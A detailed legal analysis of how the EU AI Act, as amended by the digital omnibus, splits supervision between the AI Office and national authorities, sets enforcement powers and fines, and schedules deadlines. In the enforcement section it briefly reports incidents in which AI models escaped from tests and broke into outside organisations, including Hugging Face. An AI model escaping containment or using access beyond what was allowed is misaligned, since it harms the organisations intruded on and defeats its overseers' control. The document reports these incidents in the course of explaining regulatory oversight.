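The platform branch relies on the Digital Services Act (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065), the EU's law on online intermediaries. Under that law, the Commission designates services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large online platforms or search engines. It then supervises their compliance with special duties, such as assessing the risks they create for society.

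This branch does not require a general-purpose model. An algorithm that can only rank videos comes under the AI Office if it is part of a designated platform, whether or not the platform's owner developed it. Because the exceptions don't apply, even a symptom checker that legally counts as a medical device would come under the AI Office if a designated search engine integrated it. A national authority would still supervise the same checker on a hospital's website.

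One system can therefore be subject to two laws that the Commission enforces. According to recital 32, the "first point of entry" for assessing the system is the Digital Services Act, which requires the platform to assess its risks, reduce them and undergo audits. The Commission staff who enforce that law may ask the AI Office for an opinion, for example on whether the system breaks one of the AI Act's bans. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards.

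Under the recital, authorities should also take into account any final fine that the same provider has received for the same conduct, so that the total remains proportionate. They may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the provider agrees. For example, if an audit under the Digital Services Act suggested that a platform's chatbot manipulates vulnerable users, and the platform refused consent, the AI Office would presumably have to gather the evidence again using its own powers. This protects the company but reduces the benefit of having one institution enforce both laws.

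Ireland, where many large platforms have their European headquarters, objected to this branch in particular. It proposed that the AI Office act only if the authority in the platform's home country had not already acted on the same infringement, an arrangement it considered closer to how the Digital Services Act divides responsibility. It also wanted time to see whether the Act's division worked before the EU centralised anything else. The European Parliament and Council of the EU did not adopt the proposal, so a platform's home country has no priority over the AI Office.

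### Six cases

| System | Who supervises the provider | Deciding point | Who supervises a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own chatbot | AI Office | Same provider for model and system | National authority, if the deployer is unrelated |
| A start-up's recruitment tool on a licensed model | National authority | Different companies developed the model and the tool | National authority |
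| A subsidiary's tool on its parent's model | AI Office | Same undertaking | AI Office within the group, otherwise a national authority |
| A developer's safety system for an electricity grid | National authority | Critical infrastructure exception | National authority |
| Another firm's chatbot inside a designated platform | AI Office | Platform branch | National authority, even for the platform itself |
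| A developer's chatbot used by an unrelated bank | AI Office | Same provider for model and system | National authority |

The simplest case is a company that offers a chatbot built on its own model. The AI Office supervises the company for both the model and the chatbot, and no national authority supervises it for either.

A national authority supervises the start-up's recruitment tool, while the AI Office continues to supervise the company that licensed the model to the start-up. If the national authority cannot finish investigating the tool without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3), which the omnibus left in place. The start-up's supervisor could change if the model developer bought the start-up, which would bring both into the same undertaking, or if the start-up fine-tuned the model so heavily that it became the provider of a new general-purpose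 model. The Commission's one-third rule for fine-tuning therefore also affects who supervises the finished product.

Under the proposal, a national authority would probably have supervised the subsidiary's tool, because the parent and the subsidiary are separate companies. Under the final law, the AI Office supervises the tool, including its use by the parent's personnel department. If an unrelated employer uses the same tool, a national authority supervises that use.

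An AI system that prevents dangerous overloads on the electricity grid is a safety component, so it falls under the exception. A system that only makes the grid cheaper to run might fall outside the omnibus's narrower definition of a safety component. The new definition may therefore have moved some grid software from national authorities to the AI Office.

When an outside firm provides the chatbot inside a designated platform, the AI Office supervises the firm. Because the two companies are unrelated, a national authority supervises the platform's own duties as a deployer, even though the Commission already supervises the platform under the Digital Services Act. This changes if the platform offers the chatbot under its own name and so becomes its provider. If the firm built the chatbot on someone else's model and also sells it on its own website, a national authority would seem to supervise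 the website version, although Article 75(1) does not expressly address a system sold both ways.

The bank is a deployer, so the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the bank. If the developer has clearly excluded credit scoring but the bank uses the chatbot for it anyway, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The exception for financial institutions then applies, and the national financial supervisor is responsible. The employer from the earlier example, which screens applicants with a chatbot, has no such exception. It would probably stay under national supervision because it did not develop the model. A stricter reading could support AI Office supervision, because the same company developed both the model and the chatbot, which is the condition in Article 75(1).

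### How a national authority can ask the AI Office to act

A national authority may be the first to hear about a problem with a system that it cannot investigate. Slovakia told the Council of the EU that national authorities should be able to raise concerns without waiting for the AI Office to ask for their views. The Netherlands warned that if the AI Office chose not to act, a national authority could not intervene, even if it suspected a breach.

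The negotiators responded with Article 75(2a). It appears only in the agreement column of their May table, so it probably took shape during the final talks. The procedure works as follows:

1. The national authority needs well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect that a provider or deployer under the AI Office has broken the Act.
2. It sends a request through its country's single point of contact, the body that represents the national authorities under the Act. The request must name the company, describe the facts, cite the provisions concerned and explain the suspicion, including any harm.
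3. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request.
4. Within four months of receiving it, the AI Office must tell the contact point whether it intends to use its powers or, if not, why.
5. If it acts, it must periodically report major developments and the outcome. Recital 34 gives the opening of proceedings, a fine and the withdrawal of a system as examples.

If the request arrives on 1 October, the answer is due by 1 February. The answer only has to state whether the AI Office will act. An investigation could take much longer, and Article 75(2a) sets no deadline for finishing one.

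The AI Office can also refuse, but it must give reasons. The article provides no appeal, and a refusal does not return the case to the national authority, so the gap the Netherlands described is smaller but still there. The national authority can act against unrelated deployers, for instance by investigating the bank that uses the chatbot, but this would not force the developer to fix it.

Under Article 75a(2), a national authority with "reason to suspect" a breach may also make a less formal request for the AI Office to look into it. This request has no required contents and no four-month deadline. An authority with only weak evidence could start there, but it has to make the more demanding request to be guaranteed an answer.

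Article 75(2a) also contains a wrong cross-reference. It requires the national authority to assist the AI Office "in accordance with paragraph 1a", but that paragraph is about reporting serious incidents. The duty to assist was in paragraph 1a of the May draft and is in paragraph 1b of the final law. The meaning is clear enough that the mistake should not matter.

### The case for one supervisor

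The case for centralisation is strongest for chatbots. A chatbot works in much the same way in every member state, but 27 national authorities could disagree on whether it makes clear enough that users are talking to a machine. Many of its faults also originate in the model, which the AI Office already supervises. A national authority would have to build up the same expertise and might need to ask the developer for information the AI Office already has.

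The argument is weaker for specialised products. A supervisor needs to understand employment and discrimination law at least as well as model training to judge whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly. The Netherlands warned the Council of the EU that the AI Office would sometimes lack the relevant expertise and could burden companies unnecessarily. The final law lets the office appoint outside experts, including specialists from national authorities if those authorities agree. This helps if the national authorities can spare them.

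Centralisation also puts competitors under different supervisors. Suppose the model company and the recruitment firm from the earlier example sell rival ranking tools built on the same model. The AI Office supervises the company's tool and a national authority supervises the firm's, and the two supervisors could interpret the same duty differently. Germany complained that the supervisor would depend arbitrarily on who developed the model instead of on how risky the system was. Under Recital 4, authorities should try to avoid such differences, but the recital provides no procedure for resolving them.

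Germany supported a narrower version in which the AI Office would supervise systems from providers of models with systemic risk, except systems related to Annex I products. This would still have covered chatbots from the most advanced developers, while smaller developers could have kept their national supervisors. The final law applies to all general-purpose models, so a small company with a modest model of its own also comes under the AI Office.

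### National competence

Estonia questioned whether the change respected subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. It objected that the AI Office would have exclusive competence regardless of a system's risk or cross-border effects, and proposed limiting that competence to cross-border cases.

The European Commission had dealt with subsidiarity in two sentences, arguing that the AI Act was an EU law and so had to be amended at EU level. This explains why only the EU could change the rules on supervision, but not why supervision itself had to move to the AI Office. A better reason is that most software crosses borders easily, and Estonia's test would have led to disputes over which cases were cross-border. Still, the EU could probably have let Estonia supervise a tool sold only to Estonian schools without much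 harm.

Governments were especially worried about their own institutions. The Netherlands feared on-site investigations by the AI Office at courts, police forces and other public bodies that use AI. Poland was concerned that the Commission could gain access to public databases containing the personal data of millions of people. It wanted detailed limits to prevent the AI Office from identifying individuals.

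The final law meets most of the Dutch concern. Public bodies that merely use a developer's system are unrelated deployers, so they remain under national supervision. Article 75(1c) requires the national market surveillance authority to assist the AI Office if an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or AI system. The law addresses less of Poland's concern. The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act and must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the law contains no specific rule against identifying people in public databases.

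### Distance from the people affected

A person harmed by an AI system may find it easier to deal with an authority in their own country and language. People can complain directly to the AI Office, which can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf. The Office must notify the national authority concerned before it restricts a system or withdraws it from that country's market.

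The provider of a high-risk system normally reports a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. If the system comes under the AI Office, the provider reports to the office instead, and the office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. If an Irish-based provider's system causes serious harm in Portugal, Article 75(1a) therefore guarantees that the Irish authority is informed, but not that the Portuguese authority is. Portugal had asked the Council of the EU how the new reporting duty would work for incidents with effects in a particular country. Nothing in the article stops the AI Office from informing the Portuguese authority as well, and it would be sensible to do so.

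### Independence from the Commission's political leadership

Austria objected most sharply, arguing that authorities supervising police, migration, asylum, border control and democratic processes must be independent, so that nobody in the political chain of command can use their powers to interfere. In its view, an EU body that was not independent of political functions could not meet this condition. It also wanted national authorities to keep enforcing the bans in Article 5, because these protect fundamental rights.

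The exceptions address part of this objection by excluding the courts' systems, and those that police and border authorities provide, from the AI Office's authority. There is no general exception for the bans, so if a developer's own chatbot breaks one, only the AI Office can act against the developer.

Spain saw a different conflict of interest. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale. Under the proposal, the Commission could have carried out that assessment and then supervised the same system. The final law requires the Commission to entrust the assessment to notified bodies, the specialised organisations that certify products. They act on the Commission's behalf, so the separation is not complete.

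The question of political independence remains, because the Commission came under American pressure over the AI Act in trade talks and now also decides whether to investigate American companies' chatbots.

The AI Office can come under political pressure, but there are some protections. The office has to publish its decisions on breaches and fines, the Court of Justice can review them, and the office must give reasons if it declines to act on a national authority's formal request. The Commission has also enforced competition law against large companies for decades while carrying out its political work. National authorities can come under political pressure too, but Article 70 of the AI Act requires them to act independently and impartially. Austria proposed applying the same article to the AI Office, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU did not include this.

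## The AI Office's powers over systems and over models

The AI Office now enforces the AI Act under two sets of rules. When it investigates a chatbot that a company built on its own model, it uses Articles 75a to 75d, which the omnibus added. When it investigates the model itself, it uses Articles 88 to 94 and 101, which the omnibus left unchanged, along with a July 2026 Commission regulation on procedure.

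The same fault can fall under both the system rules and the model rules. If the model company's chatbot manipulates vulnerable users into harmful decisions, the chatbot might break one of the bans in Article 5, and the company might also have breached Article 55 by failing to assess the risk of manipulation in the model. The AI Office would have to keep the two matters legally separate, because its powers and the company's rights differ between them.

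### Why the powers are in the law itself

The Commission's November 2025 proposal gave the AI Office the general powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems. It left an implementing act to define the enforcement powers, the procedures, and the penalties within the ceilings of Article 99, so the Commission would have drafted most of the rules for its own investigations.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU wrote the powers into four new articles instead. Only another law can now widen these powers, which matters most for intrusive ones such as searching offices. The Commission can still adopt an implementing act, but Article 75d(3) limits it to practical arrangements for showing a company the evidence in its case.

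Under Recital 33, the office also cannot avoid the new limits by relying on a broader power. For example, the EU's general law on product checks, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, has its own inspection power, but the office must still follow the conditions in Article 75a. Where the new articles set no conditions, as with ordering a recall, the office can use the general law directly.

### Investigating a system

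The AI Office can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and must then notify the company. It can also use its powers before opening an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint.

The AI Office can ask a company for information by "simple request" or by decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A request by decision is binding, and the company can challenge it in the Court of Justice. The office can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it and keep relevant documents. For high-risk systems, it can ask for the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code.

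During an inspection, officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission for such an inspection. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the office's file.

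The power to enter premises applies only within the EU. If a developer has laboratories in California and a sales office in Dublin, officials could search only the Dublin office. For everything else, they would depend on remote inspections and orders to supply information. These may be enough for software, but they give the company more control over what officials see.

### Commitments, findings and penalties

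A company can try to end the case by offering commitments. In the manipulation example, it might promise to change how the chatbot responds to users who seem distressed. Under Article 75b, the office can make the promise binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its promise or supplied incomplete or misleading information.

Otherwise, the office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. Article 75c gives no deadline for the company's reply, but the general law on product checks sets a minimum of ten working days, except in urgent cases. The company can also see the office's file. The two negotiate the terms of access, and the office sets them if they disagree. The company has no right to see internal documents or the office's correspondence with national authorities.

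If the office then finds a breach, it can order the company to comply within a reasonable period. It can also fine the company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those missing from the list in Article 99(4) that applies to national authorities, such as the duty to support staff's AI literacy. A model developer that ignored this duty for its chatbot could therefore be fined up to 3% of turnover, while the penalty for a recruitment firm under national supervision would depend on national law. Fines must be proportionate, so the maximum would be hard to justify for a lack of staff training.

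The office can also impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate daily until a company does what the office has ordered, such as answering a binding request or submitting to an inspection. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase both these payments and ordinary fines.

The office has five years to impose a penalty, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. It has another five years to enforce a final decision. Under Article 75c, "the implementing act referred to in Article 75d(3)" is to specify what interrupts these periods, but Article 75d(3) mentions only access to the file. Recital 33 shows that the legislators wanted the Commission to be able to regulate limitation periods too, although a company fined late might still dispute the fine.

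### Investigating a model

The office may use its formal powers over models when its technical dialogues with providers are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A complaint from a company that builds on the model (Article 89) or an alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) can also start a case.

The formal powers build on one another:

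1. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the provider has to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
2. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
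4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, ignored a request or a required measure, or refused access for an evaluation.

The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. In the manipulation example, the office would have to test the model before demanding safeguards in it. Documents and users' complaints might be enough for the office to demand safeguards in the chatbot. In talks before the Commission requires such a measure for a model with systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

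None of these articles lets officials search a company's premises. The inspection power in Article 75a covers only the office's tasks concerning systems, so the office could not use it to look for evidence about a model. If officials came across such evidence while inspecting the chatbot, they could perhaps use it, because Article 75a requires only that the information serve the purposes of the AI Act. Article 94 gives model providers the same basic right to a hearing that companies have under the general law on product checks.

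### How evaluations and fining proceedings work

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules for evaluating models and for proceedings that may end in a fine. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission can ask for much more access to a model than a customer has, including its source code, its weights (parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask for the same access as the provider's employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Without those logs, it is harder for the provider to learn which tests the AI Office runs and adjust the model to pass them.

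The office can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider or any other provider during at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically exclude the expert. A strict ban might have left few candidates, since people who know how to test frontier models often work for the companies that build them. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if it comes to doubt the expert's independence.

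In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This could be much faster than evaluating the model first. But the power appears in an implementing regulation based on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which concern arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. A company might argue that the Commission needed clearer authority from the legislators to block a product, and only the Court of Justice could settle that.

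Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. In principle, its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, but they may not share the contents with the provider. This protects competitors that have supplied information, but it also means that the provider's own engineers, who may understand the evidence best, cannot see all of it.

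The time limits for models are clearer than those for systems. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and the period restarts whenever it takes a step in the investigation, such as requesting information. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the Commission first requested information about it in September 2029, it would have until September 2034 to impose a fine. Further steps could extend this, but only to September 2036, plus any time a case was before the Court of Justice.

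### The two sets of powers compared

| | Systems | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 75a to 75d | Articles 88 to 94 and 101, with Regulation 2026/1755 |
| Who can formally complain | Anyone | Companies that build on the model |
| Search of premises | Yes, within the EU | No |
| Technical access | The system and, if it is high-risk, its training data and source code under certain conditions | Source code, weights and hosting infrastructure |
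| Binding commitments | Any company under investigation | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Urgent measures | General powers under the law on product checks | Interim measures, including keeping a model off the market |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 10 working days, except in urgent cases | 21 days |
| Highest fine | 7% of worldwide turnover or EUR 35 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million |
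| Daily penalty payments | Yes | None in Article 101 |
| Time limit for fines | Five years, with the rules on interruption still missing | Five years, extendable to ten |

The Commission's regulation on models mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its articles on time limits, but it cannot create such a penalty because Article 101 provides only for fines. If the model company refused to hand over its model's weights, the Commission could fine it for the refusal but could not add a further sum for each day it continued to refuse.

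### What a company with EUR 10 billion in turnover could pay

For large companies, each ceiling is the percentage or the fixed amount, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the ceiling for model providers this way. For a company with a worldwide turnover of EUR 10 billion, the percentage is higher for every ceiling.

| Breach | Percentage of annual turnover | Maximum fine |
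|---|---|---|
| A system breaks a ban in Article 5 | 7% | EUR 700 million |
| Another breach concerning a system | 3% | EUR 300 million |
| False or misleading information about a system | 1% | EUR 100 million |
| A breach concerning a model | 3% | EUR 300 million |
| False or misleading information about a model | 3% | EUR 300 million |

The maximum fine for misleading the office about a model is thus three times the maximum for misleading it about a chatbot. If the company broke the ban on manipulation with its chatbot and also neglected its duties for the model, the maximum fines would total EUR 1 billion. The company could object that the office was punishing it twice for the same conduct, and both fines would have to be proportionate.

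Daily penalties are harder to calculate because the wording is ambiguous. Article 75c caps them at "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the preceding year, per day. If "average daily" applies to turnover as well as income, the calculation is:

EUR 10 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ EUR 1.37 million a day

A delay of 30 days would then cost up to EUR 41 million, and the total would reach the ordinary maximum of EUR 300 million after 219 days. If "average daily" applies only to income, the cap would be 5% of a whole year's turnover for every day:

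EUR 10 billion × 5% = EUR 500 million a day

On this reading, the company could owe its entire annual turnover after 20 days. The lower figure is far more plausible. Article 75c requires penalties to be proportionate, and a single day's delay should not draw a larger penalty than most breaches of the Act. The Digital Services Act has the same ambiguous phrase in its article on the Commission's daily penalties, but its article on national penalties refers clearly to average *daily* turnover. The legislators probably copied the phrase without noticing the ambiguity.

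The lower ceiling on fines for small mid-caps still does not cover models, and the final law also excludes banned practices from it. A small mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 100 million could therefore pay at most EUR 3 million for an ordinary breach concerning its chatbot, but up to EUR 15 million for one concerning its model.

### Staff for the new work

According to the proposal's financial statement, supervising the additional systems and running an EU-level test scheme would require 53 full-time posts. The Commission planned to fill 15 by moving existing staff and the other 38 with new staff. The 15 were to be five officials, five contract staff with legal or procedural expertise, three people for the test scheme and two for IT. The plan set aside about EUR 11.9 million for 2026 and 2027.

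How many systems the AI Office can supervise with 53 posts depends on the kind of system. Checking whether a chatbot's users are told that it is a machine should take little time, but for a high-risk system the office might have to examine training data and source code.

The new work competes with the supervision of models, at least to some extent. In the statement, the Commission said the office's staff were "fully allocated" to implementing the Act and were enough only for the tasks it had then. Moving 15 of them therefore takes time away from existing work, including work on models. The statement gives no headcount for the office or for its work on models, so the size of the loss is unclear. The Commission also expected some gains, because people who have evaluated a model already know a good deal about the systems built on it.

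The AI Office has four months to answer a national authority's formal request about a system, but it has no similar deadline for evaluating a model. In a busy month, managers might reasonably deal with the request first.

The office may have too few people even without the new tasks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030, about three times the number the Commission estimated for all the new work on systems and the test scheme.

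The European Parliament and Council of the EU responded to the general concern with Article 64(3), under which the office "shall be allocated adequate resources". The clause applies without prejudice to the budgetary procedure, so the office can cite it in budget talks, but it doesn't guarantee any money. Recital 29 also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. In the Commission's estimate, 48 of the 53 posts were for external staff, mostly on contracts, so following the recital would require changing the staffing plan as well as funding it.

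Fines go into the EU's general budget, so they will not fund the AI Office's work. But when a company's system breaks the rules, the office can charge the company the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The office could use its powers over model providers from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced three channels for reporting breaches. Anyone can use the complaint tool, but only for systems that the office supervises. People who work with a provider can use the whistleblower tool for both systems and models, and companies that build on a model can use the third channel to report its provider. None of these channels is open to an outsider with a complaint about a model, such as a novelist who suspects that its provider has no proper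 copyright policy. The office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, partly to support the testing of models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed this was the first use of the new powers. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

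Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and took the letters as a sign that it now expected companies to have their documentation ready.

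The title could mislead a company that had read only the omnibus. Under Article 75a, nobody has to answer a simple request about a system. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. A model provider would therefore be unwise to treat the letter as optional without checking its legal basis.

The letters followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside organisations. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that Virkkunen was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. Ten days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), Regnier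 also mentioned recalling models "in extreme cases", a step the Commission had not previously raised publicly in connection with specific incidents.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The cases concerned a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

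"Investigating" here includes requesting information, which the Commission can do without opening the proceedings that lead to a fine. The reports on these cases describe only such requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, reported that the Commission was still questioning the two companies. The AI Office had briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work eight days earlier.

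*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The models escaped from tests, so the testing exemption in Article 2(8) may apply. The office's questions may be lawful even if the break-ins are exempt, because external evaluation and monitoring of use also matter for models that the companies already sell in the EU. If either company refused to answer, arguing that the Act did not apply, the Commission could fine it, and on appeal the Court of Justice could decide how far the testing exemption extends.

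## Postponed deadlines for systems and unchanged dates for models

The omnibus did not change the start dates for the model rules, so the AI Office could send its first letters to model providers in August 2026. The omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, from that same month to December 2027 or August 2028. A company that sells both a model and a recruitment tool therefore has to meet two sets of deadlines.

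### The two calendars

Article 113 makes 2 August 2026 the general start date of the AI Act, with exceptions that include one for Chapter V, the rules on general-purpose models. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a guide by the law firm William Fry, reproduces the wording and shows that Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 101, on fines for model providers, applies only from the general date. The omnibus rewrote the exceptions for bans and high-risk systems but not the one for Chapter V.

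| Date | Rules on models | Rules on systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | – | The original bans and the AI literacy duty start |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties start for newly released models | – |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the duties and fine providers | Chatbot providers must tell users that they face a machine, and new generative systems must mark their output (original date for Annex III high-risk duties) |
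| 2 December 2026 | – | New bans start, and older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply | (Original date for Annex I high-risk duties) |
| 2 December 2027 | – | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | – | High-risk duties start for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | – | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

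For a year, model providers had duties that the AI Office could not enforce. Its powers to investigate models, and the fines for model providers, applied only from the Act's general application date in August 2026. The Act's other rules on penalties had started on 2 August 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. A model provider that ended a breach before August 2026 is presumably safe from a fine for it, because Article 101 did not yet apply, but a provider whose breach continued past that date can be fined.

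Article 111(3), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers replace their leading models quickly, so the extra time mostly helps companies that still sell older ones. A fine-tuned version released in 2026 normally counts as the same model as its 2025 original, so it might share the later deadline.

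### A start date that depended on standards

Under the Commission's proposal, the start date for the high-risk duties would have depended on a Commission decision confirming that companies had adequate support for complying, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The duties would have started six months after that decision for Annex III uses and twelve months after it for Annex I products. They would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively at the latest, even without a decision.

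If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the support was adequate, the recruitment firm from the earlier example would have had to comply from 1 August 2027, four months before the final date. A maker of AI-based medical devices would have had until 1 February 2028. If the Commission had instead decided on 1 July 2027, the six-month period would have ended on 1 January 2028, but the recruitment firm would still have had to comply from the final date, 2 December 2027.

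The condition could therefore make the duties start before the final dates, but not after them. If the Commission had decided on 27 July 2026, the day the omnibus entered into force, the firm's duties would have started on 27 January 2027. In the summer of 2026, the firm would have known only that its deadline would fall between January and December 2027.

The European Commission's proposal added new dates to Article 113 but kept an older exception that applied Article 6(1) from 2 August 2027. Article 6(1) classifies AI in regulated products as high-risk. A medical device maker would therefore have found both that date and a possible start in August 2028 in the same article. The final law replaced the older exception.

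### Why the legislators kept only the final dates

The main reason was certainty about timing, since a company needs to know when its duties start before it can budget for testing or book an outside assessor. Soon after the proposal appeared, SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex.

Parliament's two rapporteurs accepted that late standards, guidelines and national authorities made a postponement necessary, but they wanted the dates in the law itself, as PPC Land reported. A draft opinion from Parliament's legal affairs committee also rejected "floating" dates, according to *The Digital Omnibus isn’t a way to just buy time*, an article by the compliance training company VinciWorks. The Council favoured fixed deadlines too, according to a summary by Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026),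 so there was little left to negotiate on this point.

FESI, a sporting goods federation, had called for removing the condition, and the European Outdoor Group noted that the rapporteurs' draft did so. FESI had also wanted one date for both annexes, but the legislators kept two. In recital 40 of the final law, the European Union states that the gap between the two dates matches the one in the original Act, although it has shrunk from twelve months to eight.

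With fixed dates, job applicants must wait until December 2027 for the rules' protection even if the standards are ready early that year. Under its own proposal, the Commission could have started the duties sooner. Companies also bear a risk, because the duties will start even if the standards are late again. Recital 40 only says that the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in time. The proposal's final dates carried the same risk, so companies lost little when the condition was dropped.

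The postponement nearly came too late. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025) had warned that if legislators did not adopt it by 2 August 2026, the original rules would apply for a few months and then stop applying. She noted that Parliament had needed about nine months just to adopt its mandate on an earlier omnibus on sustainability. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators on the AI omnibus failed to agree in April 2026 and succeeded only in May.

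### One company from 2025 to 2028

Suppose the model company released a model with systemic risk in the EU in October 2025. In March 2026 it began selling its own recruitment tool built on that model. The tool ranks applicants, chats with them and writes a short assessment of each.

The ordinary duties and the systemic-risk duties applied to the model from its release, and the notification duty applied earlier. When the tool went on sale in March, the company had to comply with the Act's bans and make sure its staff understood AI, but it needed no risk management system or human oversight for the tool.

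On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine the company over its model. The high-risk duties for recruitment tools were originally due to start the same day. Instead, the main change for the tool was that it had to let applicants know they were chatting with a machine. Since 2 December 2026 the tool must also mark the assessments it writes as AI-generated.

Nothing changes for the company on 2 August 2027, because it released its model after August 2025. The high-risk duties for recruitment tools start on 2 December 2027, but they do not yet apply to this one. Under Article 111(2), they apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date.

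According to Recital 39, this protection covers the whole "type and model" of a system, so one lawful sale before the deadline is enough. The company could sign up new customers for the same tool in 2028 without meeting the high-risk duties, but a competitor that launches a similar tool on 3 December 2027 would have to meet all of them immediately.

Suppose that in March 2028 the company wants to move the tool to a new model, which ranks applicants differently. This would probably count as a significant change in design. The company would then need risk management, data governance, logs and human oversight in place before selling the new version. It would also have to meet the systemic-risk duties for the new model, if that model qualifies. If the company kept the old design, its tool could still be outside the high-risk rules at the end of 2028.

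Tools intended for public authorities are an exception and have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. The law firm Cooley lists this date as an extension from August 2026, which could mislead a supplier. The 2030 date was already in the original Act, and it applies only to systems already on the market before the high-risk duties start, so a company that launches a new tool for public employment offices in 2028 has to comply immediately.

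### What the AI Office can enforce on the tool before December 2027

Because the company built both the tool and its model, the AI Office supervises the tool. It can already enforce the following duties.

| Duty | Start date for this tool | What a breach might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, Article 5 | From its launch, with additions on 2 December 2026 | The tool infers applicants' emotions in video interviews, which the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace probably covers |
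| AI literacy, Article 4 | From its launch, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 | The company does nothing to help its staff understand the tool |
| Telling people that they face a machine, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | The interview chatbot passes as a human recruiter |
| Marking generated content, Article 50(2) | 2 December 2026 | Written assessments carry no machine-readable mark |

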